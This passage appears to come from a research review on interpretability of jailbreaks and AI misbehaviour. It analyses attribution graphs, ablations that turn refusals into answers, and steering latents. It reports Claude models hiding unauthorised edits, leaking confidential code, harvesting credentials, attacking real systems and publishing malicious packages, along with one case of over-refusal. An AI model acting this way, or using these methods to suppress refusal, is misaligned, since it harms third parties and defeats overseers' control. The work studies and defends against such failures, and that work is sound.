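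4. When the sentence ends, harmful-request latents and latents for the start of a new sentence together produce a refusal.

The researchers tested the second step by activating one of the latents for making the weapon as soon as the word appeared. This activated the harmful-request latents and could make the model refuse at once. Latents for the weapon in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%, so the effect depended on the specific concept that seemed to be missing. But the researchers set the latent to ten times its later activity, so the experiment shows that the concept can trigger a refusal but does not show whether restoring it to a normal level would have been enough.

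The fourth step is less certain. Suppressing the new-sentence latents mostly made the model refuse more directly when attention was held fixed, but the model kept answering when attention could change in response. The mechanism that mattered evidently depended on changes in attention, which the graphs do not explain because they treat attention as fixed.

In the toy model's terms, this jailbreak starts like A, with low recognition of harm (h), and continues like B, where the harm is recognised but something else prevails. An explanation based on the reply's first token, such as LOCA's, would cover only the start. The sequence may also be specific to this prompt, because changing one innocuous word made the model likely to refuse at the third step.

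### A failed jailbreak with an unexpected cause

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a failed jailbreak that disguised the same word more simply. The researchers expected it to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, but the graph suggested that the model refused for a different reason, in which the latents for making the weapon played no visible part.

If so, the model should also refuse a harmless version of the prompt that asks how to detect the weapon. It did refuse, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. The disguised word even made the model refuse a simple question about detection that it normally answers. Researchers had used a graph for one prompt to find an unknown case of over-refusal, which is better evidence for the graph than a plausible explanation of the original prompt would be.

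The graph still did not explain why the disguise caused a refusal. Tracing back from the harmful-request latents led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculate that the model had learned to refuse text that looks like a known jailbreak, but they found no latent for this. Some latents had misleading labels. One that seemed to concern making bombs also responded to usernames and an emoji.

### Graphs for pairs of prompts

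A graph for one prompt cannot show which of the graph's features distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attack, on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They measured how much the graphs differed overall, how many latents the attack suppressed, how many new ones emerged, and how much the attack changed the strongest paths.

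They called the last measure path rerouting. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and rerouting is the size of the change in strength divided by the original strength. If a path has weights of 0.5 and 0.4, its strength is 0.2. If the attack lowers the second weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05 and rerouting is 0.75. They averaged rerouting over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph.

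| Measure | Correlation with attack success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Suppressed latents | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| New latents | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks redirect computation instead of merely switching latents on or off. The evidence is weak because only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so one wrong label could change the result considerably. They also generated only ten tokens of each response, and two of the four successes began with phrases that could easily introduce a refusal. They report that one of these two gave technical content in a longer response.

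All four successful attacks moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Among the 11 attacks that did this, the successes scored at least 0.88 for rerouting and the failures scored 0.67 or less. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the chance of such a perfect split would be 1 in 330. But the researchers set the threshold after seeing the results, and they added one of the successes to this group even though their own sorting rule had put it elsewhere.

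A larger test on 500 further pairs was inconclusive. Although 42 attacks succeeded, rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, because the two prompts in each pair had unrelated topics and their graphs shared no paths to compare. The main experiment also has a comparison problem, since comparing an attack with a harmless request mixes the effect of the jailbreak with the effect of asking for something harmful. Comparing the attack with the plain harmful request, as LOCA does, would avoid this.

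The researchers also removed the three new latents with the highest activity from each successful attack. This did not restore refusal in any of the four cases, and they suggest that attacks spread their effects over many latents. However, the three latents accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, and a latent's activity says little about its effect. Zero out of four is also compatible with a true success rate of almost half. They did not try restoring the paths, so whether rerouting causes jailbreaks to succeed remains untested. (The paper's abstract says that targeted interventions improved robustness, but the ones it reports all failed.)

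### Latents that stay dormant

Removing a latent can also fail because another takes its place, as backup attention heads do. Suppose latent P supports refusal, and latent Q switches on only when P is weak:

refusal signal = P + Q, with Q = max(0, 2 − P)

The model refuses if the signal is above 1. On a plain harmful request, P = 2 and Q = 0, so an attribution graph would show that P supplies the whole signal. But if a researcher removes P, Q rises to 2 and the model still refuses, which makes P look irrelevant. Removing Q alone also changes nothing. The researcher has to remove both to find that each can support refusal.

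Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of such redundancy in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of SAE latents whose ablation turned a refusal into an answer. Of the 110 latents they found in Llama, 77 were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. When they left the inactive latents out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Ablating an inactive latent can only matter if something else in the experiment would have activated it.

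As a control, removing the same number of active latents at random produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so the effect depends on which latents are removed.

The Llama result may not show a true backup for recognising harm. After the ablation, 74% of the dormant latents became active on template tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that opens every text. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the opening marker carries no information about the request. A latent that becomes active there must be reacting to the ablation, so it isn't a second detector of harmful requests. It could still affect refusal, because the model uses the marker when processing later tokens. In Gemma, the dormant latents became active on a wider range of tokens, which fits a backup better.

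A mechanism can involve few neurons and still have backups. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) report in *SoK* that only 1% to 2% of neurons have a causal influence on safety, but in a layer with 4,096 neurons that is still 41 to 82 neurons.

Redundancy makes jailbreaks especially hard to explain. If P and Q can each produce a refusal, a successful jailbreak must have kept both weak. A graph of the active latents may then show neither, because it explains what the model wrote, not why it failed to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem at the second step of their jailbreak, and found the weak harmful-request latents only by comparing the run with the plain request. Ameisen and colleagues suggest also looking for inactive latents that would switch on after a single ablation. This would find Q in the example, but not a third latent that stays off until both P and Q are ablated.

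### Attributing misaligned answers at OpenAI

The search for persona latents compared a model before and after fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead compared good and bad answers from one model. They used prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and paired one answer of each kind. They then scored each SAE latent by

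δ = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, x is the activation at one token of the prompt, and x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g shows how changing x would make the answer less probable. The formula resembles LOCA's score but uses an average in place of the plain request. Suppose a latent's projection is 2 above average, and each extra unit adds 0.3 to the log-probability of the bad answer and subtracts 0.1 from that of the good one. The latent then scores 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.2 for the good one, a difference of 0.8 towards the bad answer.

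The researchers averaged these differences over 35 pairs from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and over 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. For each model, they steered along the 100 highest-scoring latents. Many of these changed the behaviour, more than among the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

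The same latent ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative". Steering along it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. Its effect on both kinds of failure supports a partly global explanation.

Steering showed that the latent controls both behaviours, but the scores cannot explain why a particular answer was bad. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the model's activations on that prompt are identical, and the answers differ only because tokens are sampled randomly. The latent can therefore explain, at most, why a bad answer was likely.

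### Concealment latents in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have also begun to use internal evidence when a frontier model misbehaves unexpectedly, rather than only studying models that researchers built or selected for the purpose. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card, the model searched the memory of running programs for credentials, posted confidential code publicly against a user's wishes, and ended everyone's evaluations when a user asked it to end one. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that early versions also hid forbidden actions in a handful of cases, including one in which the model kept its unauthorised edits out of a project's change history.

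Latents associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. This shows only that they accompany the behaviour, since a concealment latent might be just as active if the model were reading about somebody else hiding a change. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, reports that Anthropic used gradients to identify causally important latents, but a gradient only estimates what an intervention would do. A stronger test would suppress the concealment latents and rerun the episode to see whether the model still hid its edits.

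Anthropic also used latents outside these incidents. *Section 4b*, a third summary, describes an automated system that checked samples of training transcripts for latents linked to deception and other concepts. Detection is enough for this purpose, as long as the latents are not often active in harmless transcripts.

### Rerunning real incidents

Later in 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The investigators studied three of the incidents in depth:

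- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica and attacked unrelated systems. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
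- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

The causal evidence came from resampling. The investigators edited a transcript at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it took the harmful action. For the research model, they began just after it had seen the company's name:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model backed down within ten actions |
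|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral opening added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Opening that called the environment simulated | 0% |
| Opening that called the environment real | 100% |

Evidence that the company was real affected whether the model stopped. But the original outcome was unusual, since the model stopped in only about one in 18 reruns. Someone who studied only the original transcript might have concluded that this model reliably stops when it recognises that a company is real.

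The results for Mythos 5 cast doubt on its stated reason for continuing. At one point, adding signs that the environment was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took the harmful action in about 45% of reruns, much as before. If it had continued only because it believed the environment was simulated, that share should have fallen. Telling the model explicitly that the target was live on the public internet stopped this line of attack, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

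A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suggests that the model's recent actions gave it a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents, although the models gave different reasons for what they did. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack also made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

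The internal evidence was weaker. The investigators used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as only weakly suggestive, partly because the descriptions can contain fabricated content. The tool also only reads activations, so it can't show that a hidden representation of the environment as real affected what the model did. Resampling tests causes by changing the text the model sees, so it can show which evidence mattered but not which internal quantity mediated the effect. Investigators could test whether the hidden representation affected the model's actions by changing it directly and resampling from the same point.

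Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one transcript or one model. But the newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems. A search of the training data found no single root cause.

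The investigation also corrected Anthropic's July account, which said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

### How the choice of cases limits the conclusions

A well-tested single case can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Collecting more cases doesn't help if the method explains some kinds of failure more easily than others.

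Suppose 60 of 100 jailbreaks work by disguising the request and 40 by redirecting attention. A method that ignores how attention forms might explain 21 of the first kind (35%) and 4 of the second (10%). Together these make up a quarter of the jailbreaks, which is the success rate Lindsey and colleagues estimate for their graphs. Disguise would then account for 84% of the published explanations but only 60% of the jailbreaks.

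Incident investigations select cases differently. Anthropic's final search checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so the four incidents are those in which a model did serious harm and left such signs. They don't include cases in which a model reasoned just as badly but could not reach the internet. To learn how often biased reasoning leads to harm, investigators would also need to study runs in which nothing went wrong.

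Averaging graphs over a fixed set of prompts avoids some of this selection. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen latents, loosely forming several groups, that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Latents for particular kinds of harm fed into more general harmful-request latents, which is consistent with separate judgments of harm feeding a shared refusal signal. But these results describe how refusal normally works, and the 200 prompts were not a sample of jailbreaks.

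Researchers could apply the same approach to failures by choosing the cases before seeing which ones the method can explain. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs, including for the small Gemma 2 model. LOCA's developers collected successful jailbreaks on that same model. A researcher could draw 50 of these jailbreaks at random, trace each one, and publish all 50 graphs, including those that end in error nodes.
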